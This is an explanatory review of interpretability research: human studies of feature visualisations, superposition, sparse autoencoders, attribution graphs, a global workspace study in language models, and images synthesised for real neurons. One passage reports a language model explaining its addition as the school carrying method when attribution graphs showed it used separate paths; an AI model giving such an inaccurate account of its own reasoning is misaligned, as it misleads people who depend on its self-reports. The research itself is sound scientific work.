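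The difference between these two figures is a problem for any ranking of networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 or 27 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

But subtraction may not be the right correction, because someone who understands a unit has no need to eliminate anything. Suppose a share k of the answers come from real understanding and are always right, and the rest are right at the baseline rate b. The score is then k + (1 − k)b, so

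k = (score − b) / (1 − b).

This gives 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control experiment therefore shows that the original ranking is unreliable, but not that the reverse ranking is correct.

The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is better supported. In one version of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so nobody could answer by elimination. People still answered correctly more often with photographs (73 per cent) than with synthetic images (about 64 per cent). The gap was larger, 91 per cent against 72, when people saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. Some of that increase may have come from elimination, which is probably easier when the weakly activating images are photographs too.

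### Locating and describing a feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people can't solve by ruling out options. In the first, people click on the place in a new photograph where they think a feature is active. In the second, they briefly describe the feature and rate their confidence in the description from 1 to 5.

They used these tasks to compare six vision transformers. Two had learned from category labels. The other four were foundation models, large networks that learn from broad data and serve as a starting point for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. Since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers tested features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from each network. To keep the features similar across networks,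 they used the same 559 photographs for each network and selected the three features that mattered most to that network's classification of each photograph.

For every feature, participants saw a synthetic MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active. The study therefore measures how well people understand a feature from all this evidence combined, and cannot show how much the MACO picture contributed.

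#### Scoring a click

Activation can be concentrated in one small spot or spread over half the picture, so a raw measure of activation at the clicked point would be hard to compare across features. Colin and colleagues instead use ranks. Let p be the proportion of pixels at which the feature is no more active than at the clicked point, and m the proportion at which it is no more active than its average over the picture. The score is

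0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the most active point scores 1. Suppose someone clicks where the feature is more active than at 90 per cent of the pixels. If the activation is spread out and m is 0.5, the click scores 0.9. If the activation is concentrated and m is 0.8, the same click scores only 0.75, because a high score then requires a click much closer to the peak.

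The researchers call 0.5 the chance level, but the expected score of a random click is 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. The scale therefore somewhat disadvantages concentrated features.

#### Scoring a description

Nobody has a list of correct descriptions, so the researchers used two substitute measures. The first, plausibility, uses CLIP to measure how well a description fits small crops from the nine photographs, each showing the area where the feature was most active. Actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with the wrong feature's images score 0.19 on average. The second, agreement, measures how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature match in meaning.

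The study recruited roughly 440 people and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed its checks. The table gives the researchers' summary scores for each network, with the scores for locating features multiplied by 100.

| Network | What it learned from | Locating | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
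| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, did better than all of them on locating, plausibility and agreement, possibly partly because it had learned to sort pictures into named categories. More of its features may therefore correspond to things people can name and point to.

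The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the researchers computed the heat maps. When they rescored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B was still first, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The plausibility results were steadier, as six other models that compare images with text also ranked ViT-B above the four foundation models and SigLIP last.

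#### Capability and interpretability

Colin and colleagues compared these scores with how well the networks classified images, divided scenes into regions, and recognised which patches belong to the same object. None of the correlations was significant, so they conclude that capability does not predict interpretability.

With only six networks, though, a fairly strong relation could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The correlation between how well the networks divided scenes into regions and the plausibility of the descriptions was −0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.072). The data therefore give no reason to expect more capable networks to be easier to interpret, which agrees with the 2023 study, but they don't rule out that more capable networks tend to be harder to interpret.

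Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher. Across the six networks, this property correlated at 0.91 with locating and 0.99 with plausibility. With a concentrated feature, people can look for a definite object or texture, whereas with a diffuse one they have to guess what several large areas have in common. The way clicks were scored cannot explain this result, because it was stricter for concentrated features. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was much easier for people than its predecessor, DINOv2. But the two versions also differ in other ways, so an experiment would have to change only the locality of the features to show that it was the cause.

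### Feeling sure and being right

People were most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68, yet it ranked last on locating and agreement and second to last on plausibility. They evidently found its features easy to describe, but their descriptions often differed and fitted the photographs less well. Researchers have treated DINOv2 as a good example of interpretable features, perhaps because experts get the same impression from its pictures.

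Confidence can go along with accuracy. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, people were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. But the result for DINOv2 is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people whether a feature seems clear. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for instance, 16 students looked at pictures of features and rated each as interpretable with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". These ratings measure whether people can find an interpretation but don't test whether it is correct.

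Zhou and colleagues also relied on ratings to compare their diffusion method with MACO. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four pictures for each of 100 features, without knowing which method had produced them. They described what each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The diffusion method got the highest ratings, and the descriptions of its pictures were more alike. Agreement between raters is better evidence than confidence alone, but a diffusion model draws realistic objects, and people can agree on an object's name even if the feature responds to something else in the picture. Colin and colleagues' first task could show whether people had misread the feature, because those who had would tend to click in the wrong places.

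### Do pictures and photographs activate the same units?

A synthetic image might also mislead people because the network processes it differently from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a check that needs no human observers. If a picture made for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, including units in earlier layers for things like paws and fur.

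For each layer of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), they computed the correlation between the activations for two images. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for a photograph paired with the synthetic image of its class. They then rescaled the result, which amounts to computing

(synthetic − different) / (same − different),

where each word stands for the average correlation of those pairs. Suppose two photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.6 in some layer, a cat and an aeroplane have 0.2, and a photograph of a cat and the synthetic cat have 0.24. The result is 0.04 divided by 0.4, or 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that the synthetic cat resembles a cat as much as another cat does, and 0 that it resembles a cat no more than an aeroplane does.

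The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third, near the output unit that the program had maximised. *Feature Accentuation* similarly found that pictures grown from noise produced activations that poorly matched those of natural photographs.

Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, because they respond to details such as lighting and fine grain, which a synthetic cat need not share with a photograph. But the mismatch continued into layers whose units respond to patterns and parts of objects, where the network should respond to a good picture of a cat much as it does to a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

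That conclusion is a little too strong. The check covered only one network, one method of making pictures, and the output units. It also doesn't show that the pictures are uninformative. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen synthetic images from the same network were right 72 to 82 per cent of the time, although those images were for channels, not classes. A picture can show roughly what excites a unit even if the network processes the picture in an unusual way. But the check does undermine using such a picture to work out the steps by which the network gets from a photograph of a cat to the answer "cat", and those steps are usually what a psychologist wants to know about a model of human vision.

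The mismatch can be much worse, because researchers can build networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how the networks behave on photographs.

### What a maximum leaves unknown

Better methods might produce pictures that pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that even a perfect method of activation maximisation would leave most of a unit's behaviour undetermined. They assume that a person knows which images activate a unit most and least, knows both activations, and wants to predict the unit's activation for another image.

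Two units with two pixels as input illustrate the problem. Let x and y be the brightnesses of the pixels, each between 0 and 1, and let the activations be

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y and g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y.

| Image (x, y) | f | g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Units f and g both have their minimum of 0 when both pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when both are white, so activation maximisation gives the same picture for both. But f depends almost entirely on the first pixel and g almost entirely on the second, so the image (1, 0) gives 0.9 for f and 0.1 for g. Someone who knows only the maximum and minimum must make the same prediction for both units. Predicting 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 in each case, and any other prediction is wrong by more for one of them. They cannot even tell whether the activation will be nearer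 to the maximum or the minimum.

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the unavoidable error would be 0.49. This is close to the limit of half the range, since predicting the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than that. According to the theorem, nobody can be sure of doing better for neural networks in general. For any rule that turns the two extreme images into predictions, and any unit it is applied to, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the range.

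Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very specific. If we knew that its activation was a straight-line function of a single input, two points would be enough to determine that function, but a photograph has many thousands of inputs. Knowing that the unit belongs to a trained network is not enough, nor is knowing that its activation never falls when a pixel gets brighter, since that is true of both f and g.

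The theorem doesn't conflict with the experiments in which people predicted better than chance. It shows that any given rule would fail for some possible unit, but it does not show that such units are common in trained networks. People also use knowledge that the theorem leaves out. They know what photographs contain and what the network learned to do, so they can infer that a unit with a picture full of fur probably responds to animals.

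More examples would also help. In the two-pixel case, seeing the activation for (1, 0) would distinguish f from g, and someone who knew that the unit was a weighted sum could determine it completely from this third value. This may partly explain why photographs do well in the experiments. Nine photographs show nine ways of exciting a unit, with varied backgrounds and lighting, while synthetic images for the same unit often look much alike. But people can still learn little about the middle of the range from photographs chosen only for their high activations, which fits the sharp drop in scores when the 2023 study used less extreme test images.

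### Visualisation as a source of ideas

Defenders of these pictures can reply that nobody should use them alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they recommended looking at photographs too. Fel and colleagues describe MACO as a complement to other methods. Geirhos and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They recommend using visualisation to explore what a unit might do, but not to confirm it, and always with other evidence such as photographs from the training data.

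The experiments give only limited evidence that showing people both kinds of picture helps more than showing them one. In the 2021 study, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better at predicting the effect of the squares than people who saw either kind alone.

But none of these experiments tested exploration. Participants had to choose between two photographs, click on one, or describe a feature, but they didn't have to use what they saw to think of a new experiment. Google's pictures of dumbbells with arms attached suggest how a synthetic image might help with this. In a photograph of someone lifting a dumbbell, the arm looks like part of the scene, and a researcher might not suspect that the network had learned to associate it with the class. The arm is much harder to ignore in a picture generated from noise. The researcher could then cover the arm in many photographs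 of dumbbells, measure how far the activation falls, and compare this with the effect of covering an equally large part of the background.

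## Features that are spread over many units

Even a perfect picture of a unit is confusing if the unit responds to several unrelated things. And if a feature is spread over many units, a picture of any one of them won't show it. So before visualising a unit, a researcher needs some reason to think it is the right thing to visualise.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well single units match concepts that people have names for. They collected many pictures labelled for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the collection, and marked the areas above that level. They then scored the unit against each of 1,197 concepts by dividing the number of pixels in both the unit's areas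 and the concept's labelled areas by the number in at least one of them. If a unit's areas cover 500 pixels, lamps cover 600, and 100 pixels are in both, the score is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

The unit counted as a detector for the concept if its score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two areas of equal size reach it if they share about 8 per cent of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds gave different numbers of detectors but ranked the networks in the same order. They also asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

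Another experiment tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. Suppose one unit's activation, a, indicates lamps and another's, b, indicates beds. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two mixtures, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A later layer can recover a and b from these mixtures, so the network can work exactly as before, but the first mixture responds to both lamps and beds. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent.

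This is good evidence that training had aligned many features with single units in that network. It does not show that each unit represented only one feature, because a unit could pass the threshold for several concepts and the method kept only the best match.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units are clearly *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues made several pictures for one unit of GoogLeNet. Some showed the faces of cats and foxes, and others showed cars. The label "cat" would describe many of this unit's strongest activations but leave out the cars.

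The problem is worse in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Part of the reason is that a transformer stores information in a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. No nonlinear function acts on these numbers one at a time, so someone could rotate the whole list and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the network's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason for a feature to line up with one number in the list.

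Applying a function such as ReLU to each unit in a layer separately encourages features to line up with units. But many units in these layers are still polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues explain this with *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by letting features share units.

### Three features in two units

On this view a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the units of a layer. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. Three features can still share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

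- feature 1 is (1, 0)
- feature 2 is (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 is (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations of the two units are the sum of the patterns of all the features present, and they can be negative in this model. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's pattern, adds the products and applies ReLU.

| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
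| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference, because features 2 and 3 are absent and should read 0. ReLU sets these readings to 0, so a feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. Two features active together halve each other's readings, and three cancel out. Both units are polysemantic, since the first rises for feature 1 and falls for the other two, and the second rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3.

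Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error, summed over the three readings, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a unit each and always guess the average value, p, for feature 3, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). If each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, the shared arrangement has an error of 0.00015 and the other has 0.0099, about 65 times as much. If each is present half the time, sharing is worse, at 0.56 against 0.25. The two errors are equal when p is one third. Features that never occur together cause no error, however common each is.

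Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small networks to compress features into fewer units and then recover them. With five features and two units, a network trained on features that were nearly always present kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had units, because they could not remove the interference between features.

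The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer, so a layer with thousands of units could hold far more features than it has units, with little interference between any two features. Many features are also rare. For example, most positions in a photograph do not contain a dog's head.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. A polysemantic unit is also not proof of superposition. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes an argument by Lecomte and others that units can become polysemantic by accident of training, even when the network has enough units for every feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions noise as one possible cause. Whether or not superposition is the cause, a researcher who wants to see one feature at a time needs to find its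 direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

Nobody knows a real network's features in advance. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits research on superposition with leading to the usual method for finding them, the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it works as follows:

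1. Researchers run many inputs through the original network and record the chosen layer's activations, x.
2. An encoder turns each x into a code, z = ReLU(Wx + b). The code has one number for each item in the dictionary, usually many more than the layer has units.
3. Most of the numbers in the code should be 0. The others indicate which features are present and how strongly.
4. A decoder multiplies each item's direction by its number in the code and adds the results, which gives a reconstruction, x̂.
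5. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature, and λ sets how much this counts.

The directions in the dictionary have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the codes tiny and the directions very long.

The three-feature example shows why the penalty is necessary. When features 1 and 2 are present, the units' activations are (0.5, 0.87). The code (1, 1, 0) reconstructs them exactly, but so does (2, 2, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so the first has the lower total loss.

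The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose only feature 1 is present and λ is 0.1. The correct code of 1 gives a loss of 0.1, while a code of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.0975, made up of 0.0025 for the error and 0.095 for the penalty. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a common variant that avoids this by having no penalty. It keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the others to 0.

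### What the dictionaries contain

In that study, researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, choosing autoencoders that left less than 15 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. They described about 6,600 features by hand. Many features in the early layers concerned colours, lines and small shapes. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside a single image patch. A feature in a later layer responded to the foreheads of various animals. Some features in the middle layers were hard to name, such as one that responded to the narrow space between two objects. In every layer, people rated the features as more interpretable than single units.

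Researchers have built much larger dictionaries for language models. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote the activations of 512 units in a small language model using more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it.

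A feature may be easy to name without having any effect on what the network does. Researchers can test this by changing only that feature. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output at an extreme setting. Removing a feature at its natural strength better tests whether the network normally relies on it.

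The vision study did this for whole sets of features. It selected the features in each layer that seemed to matter most to the network's answer, set all the others to their typical values, and measured how much of the score for the class survived:

(score with the set − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing).

If the full score is 10, the score with nothing kept is 2 and the chosen features give 9.5, then those features preserve 7.5/8, or 94 per cent, of the score. Averaged over sets of different sizes and 1,500 photographs, the chosen features preserved 94.1 per cent of the score in the standard vision transformer. Sets of single units chosen in the same way preserved 61.4 per cent, and randomly chosen features 30.2 per cent. In CLIP, the gap was larger, with features preserving 82.3 per cent and units 32.4 per cent. Features therefore described what produced these networks'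 answers more compactly than units did, and this result does not depend on anyone's opinion of what the features mean.

### From features to an account of one output

To explain how the network combined its features, researchers need to know which features influenced which others, as well as which ones were important. The vision study estimates the strength of a link between two features by multiplying three numbers: how fast the later feature changes with the earlier one, how fast the class score changes with the later feature, and how far the earlier feature is from its typical value. If these are 0.5, 2 and 2, the earlier feature raised the score by about 2 through this link. The result is approximate because the rates of change may not stay constant over that distance.

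To check the links, the researchers removed the chosen features from one layer and measured the activity of the chosen features in later layers. It fell by an average of 54.5 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for sets of randomly chosen features. The selected links were therefore stronger than arbitrary ones, but much of the fall would have occurred with randomly chosen features too.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used similar diagrams, called *attribution graphs*, to explain single answers from a language model. They asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Critics of neural networks as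 explanations have asked for this kind of account, in which researchers identify an intermediate step and show that changing it changes the answer.

Another graph showed that the model added numbers by finding the rough size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths, then combining them. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the usual school method of carrying the one. A psychologist who relied on this explanation would have misunderstood how the model added.

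Each graph covers only one input, though. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples they published are not typical.

### Does the dictionary describe the network?

The most basic objection is that different training runs produce different dictionaries. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from a language model, changing only the random starting weights. When the dictionaries had about 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent were shared between runs.

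The sparsity penalty may be partly responsible. If features 1 and 2 of the two-unit layer often occur together, a larger dictionary could include their combined direction, (0.5, 0.87), as a separate item. The pair would then need one active number instead of two, which halves the penalty. Similarly, an autoencoder might learn "red car" instead of "red" and "car". Defenders of dictionaries can reply that both versions describe the same activations, as two maps may divide the same country into different regions. That is reasonable, but it means that a psychologist should not treat one dictionary as the definitive list of the network's concepts. A finding is safer if it holds in several dictionaries, or if changing the feature has the predicted effect on the original network.

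Dictionaries also lose information. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing information may be noise, or it may contain features that the autoencoder failed to find. The vision study and the attribution graphs both include the reconstruction error as a separate item, so a reader can see when an answer depends on something unexplained.

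The labels are another weak point, because people usually name a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most. Suppose a feature is active for 1,000 passages of text. The top 50 all mention bridges, but only 300 of the other 950 do. The label "bridges" looks perfect if people check only the top 50, but it is right for just 35 per cent of all the passages. People's predictions about single units also became much worse when researchers tested them on less extreme photographs. The remedy is to test a label on inputs that activate the feature weakly or moderately, and on inputs that should not activate it at all.

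It is also unclear how useful the features are. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests to a language model. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the activations did better than classifiers that used features from an autoencoder, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Features were more useful in the vision study, where they helped researchers find and correct cases in which image classifiers relied on misleading cues. These results are compatible, because someone who already knows what to look for can train a classifier to find it, while a dictionary may be more useful to someone who does not know what the network has learned. But a dictionary takes a lot of computation to train, and someone still has to interpret each feature.

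### Reportable features and the global workspace

A method from 2026 needs less computation and starts with the model's vocabulary, so its directions already have names. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to test global workspace theory, an idea from cognitive science. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many of these processes can read. A person can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

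Gurnee and colleagues looked for activation directions that make a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, more likely to output a particular word later. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out what the model could output in many contexts, not just what it is about to output in one.

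They then tested whether the model uses these directions when it is not reporting anything. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the predicted answer in 70 per cent of 50 questions.

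The directions mattered less for routine tasks. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured three structural properties that the theory associates with a workspace:

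- **Location.** The directions carried meaningful content only in a middle band of layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network.
- **Capacity.** About 25 of the directions were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.
- **Broadcasting.** Later layers amplified these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small group of components also copied them from one word's position to later ones. When the researchers disabled this group, the rate at which the model reported a concept they had inserted fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling random components of the same kind caused no such fall.

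The third property is the hardest to interpret, because the method selects directions for their effect on later output. Patrick Butlin and colleagues make this point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses Anthropic invited. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single workspace. The method also misses any concept that has no single matching item in the model's vocabulary.

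In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, welcome the parallels but point out a major difference. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas a transformer passes activation only forwards, except that the words it produces become part of its input. They also say that *ignition*, the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace, still needs a full demonstration. Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment in which they gave the model a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from the start of the middle band, the layers switched sharply to one country or the other.

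The researchers took all these measurements from language models, and did not record from any brain or compare the models' answers with those of human participants. They used the theory to decide what to look for, and found that training can produce several of the properties it describes without anyone designing them in. This makes it more plausible that such an arrangement is useful for flexible reasoning, but it is not evidence about how the brain reasons flexibly. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to differ from the model, in which the same units carry workspace content and everything else. They think the brain probably relies on specialised neurons with long-range connections, and suggest testing this by recording from large numbers of neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

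## Preferred images tested against brains

When a program maximises an artificial unit's activation, it computes that activation at every step, so the finished picture is certain to excite the unit. Neuroscientists can also synthesise an image from a model of a real neuron, but the neuron might not respond as strongly as the model predicts, so they test the prediction by showing the image to the animal and measuring the neuron's response.

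The model in question is an *encoding model*. As in the brain scores for vision networks, it is commonly a weighted sum of a trained network's activations, aᵢ(x), for an image x:

r̂(x) = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ(x).

Here r̂ is the predicted firing rate and b is a constant. Backpropagation gives the derivative of r̂ with respect to each pixel, so a researcher can apply activation maximisation to the neuron as if it were a unit in the network.

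### From recording to new image

The full procedure is a loop:

1. Researchers show an animal many images and record how strongly each neuron fires.
2. They fit the encoding model to these recordings.
3. They synthesise an image for which the model predicts the strongest response from one neuron or area.
4. They show this image to the same animal, along with control images.
5. They compare the measured responses with the predictions and with the responses to the controls.

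Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second for an even grey and 27 times a second for three pixels with brightnesses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the network consists only of the edge unit with weights 2, 0 and −2, its activations for these images are 0 and 1.1, and the fitted model is r̂ = 5 + 20a. The unit's activation is highest, at 1.5, for white, grey and black pixels, so the model predicts 35 spikes a second for this image, which was not in the recordings. A rival model, in which the neuron cannot exceed 27 spikes a second, fits the original recordings just as well, but showing the neuron the new image would distinguish the two models.

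Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, ran this loop in macaque monkeys, recording from V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), which reuses the recordings, reports that three monkeys saw each of 640 greyscale pictures between 31 and 51 times. Each picture showed one of 64 objects against a random natural background. The encoding models used activations from AlexNet.

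Bashivan and colleagues made some images to push the activity of one recording site as high as possible, and these drove the targeted sites beyond their naturally occurring levels. An image with strong contrasts might do this by exciting every neuron in the area. Contrast alone is much harder to accept as an explanation for their attempts to control whole populations of sites independently, in which they report unprecedented though imperfect success.

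### Mouse neurons and their rivals for the best image

*Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (Walker, Sinz and colleagues, 2019) compared synthesised images with several alternatives. The researchers showed 5,100 natural images to each of five awake mice while recording from over 2,000 neurons per mouse in visual area V1. Overnight they trained a convolutional network on the recordings, correcting for eye movements, pupil size and running. The network reached 77.8 per cent of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed. They then synthesised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse and showed the images to the same neurons on later days.

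Many of the synthesised images had corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, unlike the Gabor patterns that V1 neurons are traditionally thought to respond to best. A Gabor pattern is a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. The table shows how the real neurons responded to each synthesised image and the images it was compared with.

| Rival image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the synthesised image | Significantly more | Significantly more to the rival |
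| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best image from a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a natural image | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The whole natural image containing that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The synthesised image usually produced the stronger response, although many of the individual differences were not significant. The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. Walker and colleagues had also selected neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well, so the images might be less effective for V1 neurons in general.

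They used the network to search 5,000 new images for the natural patches, matching size, position and contrast. The best patches looked very similar to the synthesised images. This is good evidence that the corners and curves were not artefacts of the optimisation, which had started from random images.

### Evolving an image without an encoding model

An encoding model that is wrong about a neuron will probably also produce the wrong image. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, avoided this problem by using the neuron's own firing to choose the images. Nobody can backpropagate through a living brain, so their method, XDREAM (a reference to DeepDream), combines an evolutionary algorithm with the trained image generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used for artificial units in 2016.

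Each image had a code of 4,096 numbers. Each experiment started with 40 images based on random grey textures. A monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second, and the program ranked the codes by how strongly the neuron fired. It kept the best ten and made 30 new ones by recombining and randomly changing codes, favouring those that had produced more firing. The process ran for up to 250 generations and took one to three hours.

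Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. They mixed in fixed reference images because a neuron may become more or less excitable during a long session. The average firing rate in response to the evolving images rose by 25 to 84 spikes a second, depending on the monkey, while the average change for the reference images was between −11 and 9. The strongest responses to evolved and reference images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of these.

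They also tried the method in V1 of a seventh monkey, where they could measure each site's preferred orientation separately with striped patterns. The orientations in the evolved images correlated at 0.59 with those measurements, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

Some of the evolved images were partly recognisable. Those evolved for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots, and the natural images that excited this neuron most included monkeys' heads and torsos. Images for another site showed something like a familiar animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. Other images matched no obvious category.

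The generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, so it could have contributed some of this content. But it produced different images for different neurons and similar ones when the experimenters repeated the search for the same neuron, so the differences must largely come from the neurons. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes experiments in which one neuron's firing directs two searches at once, each with its own generator, and the images from both are randomly interleaved. A feature that appears in both searches is less likely to be an artifact of one generator.

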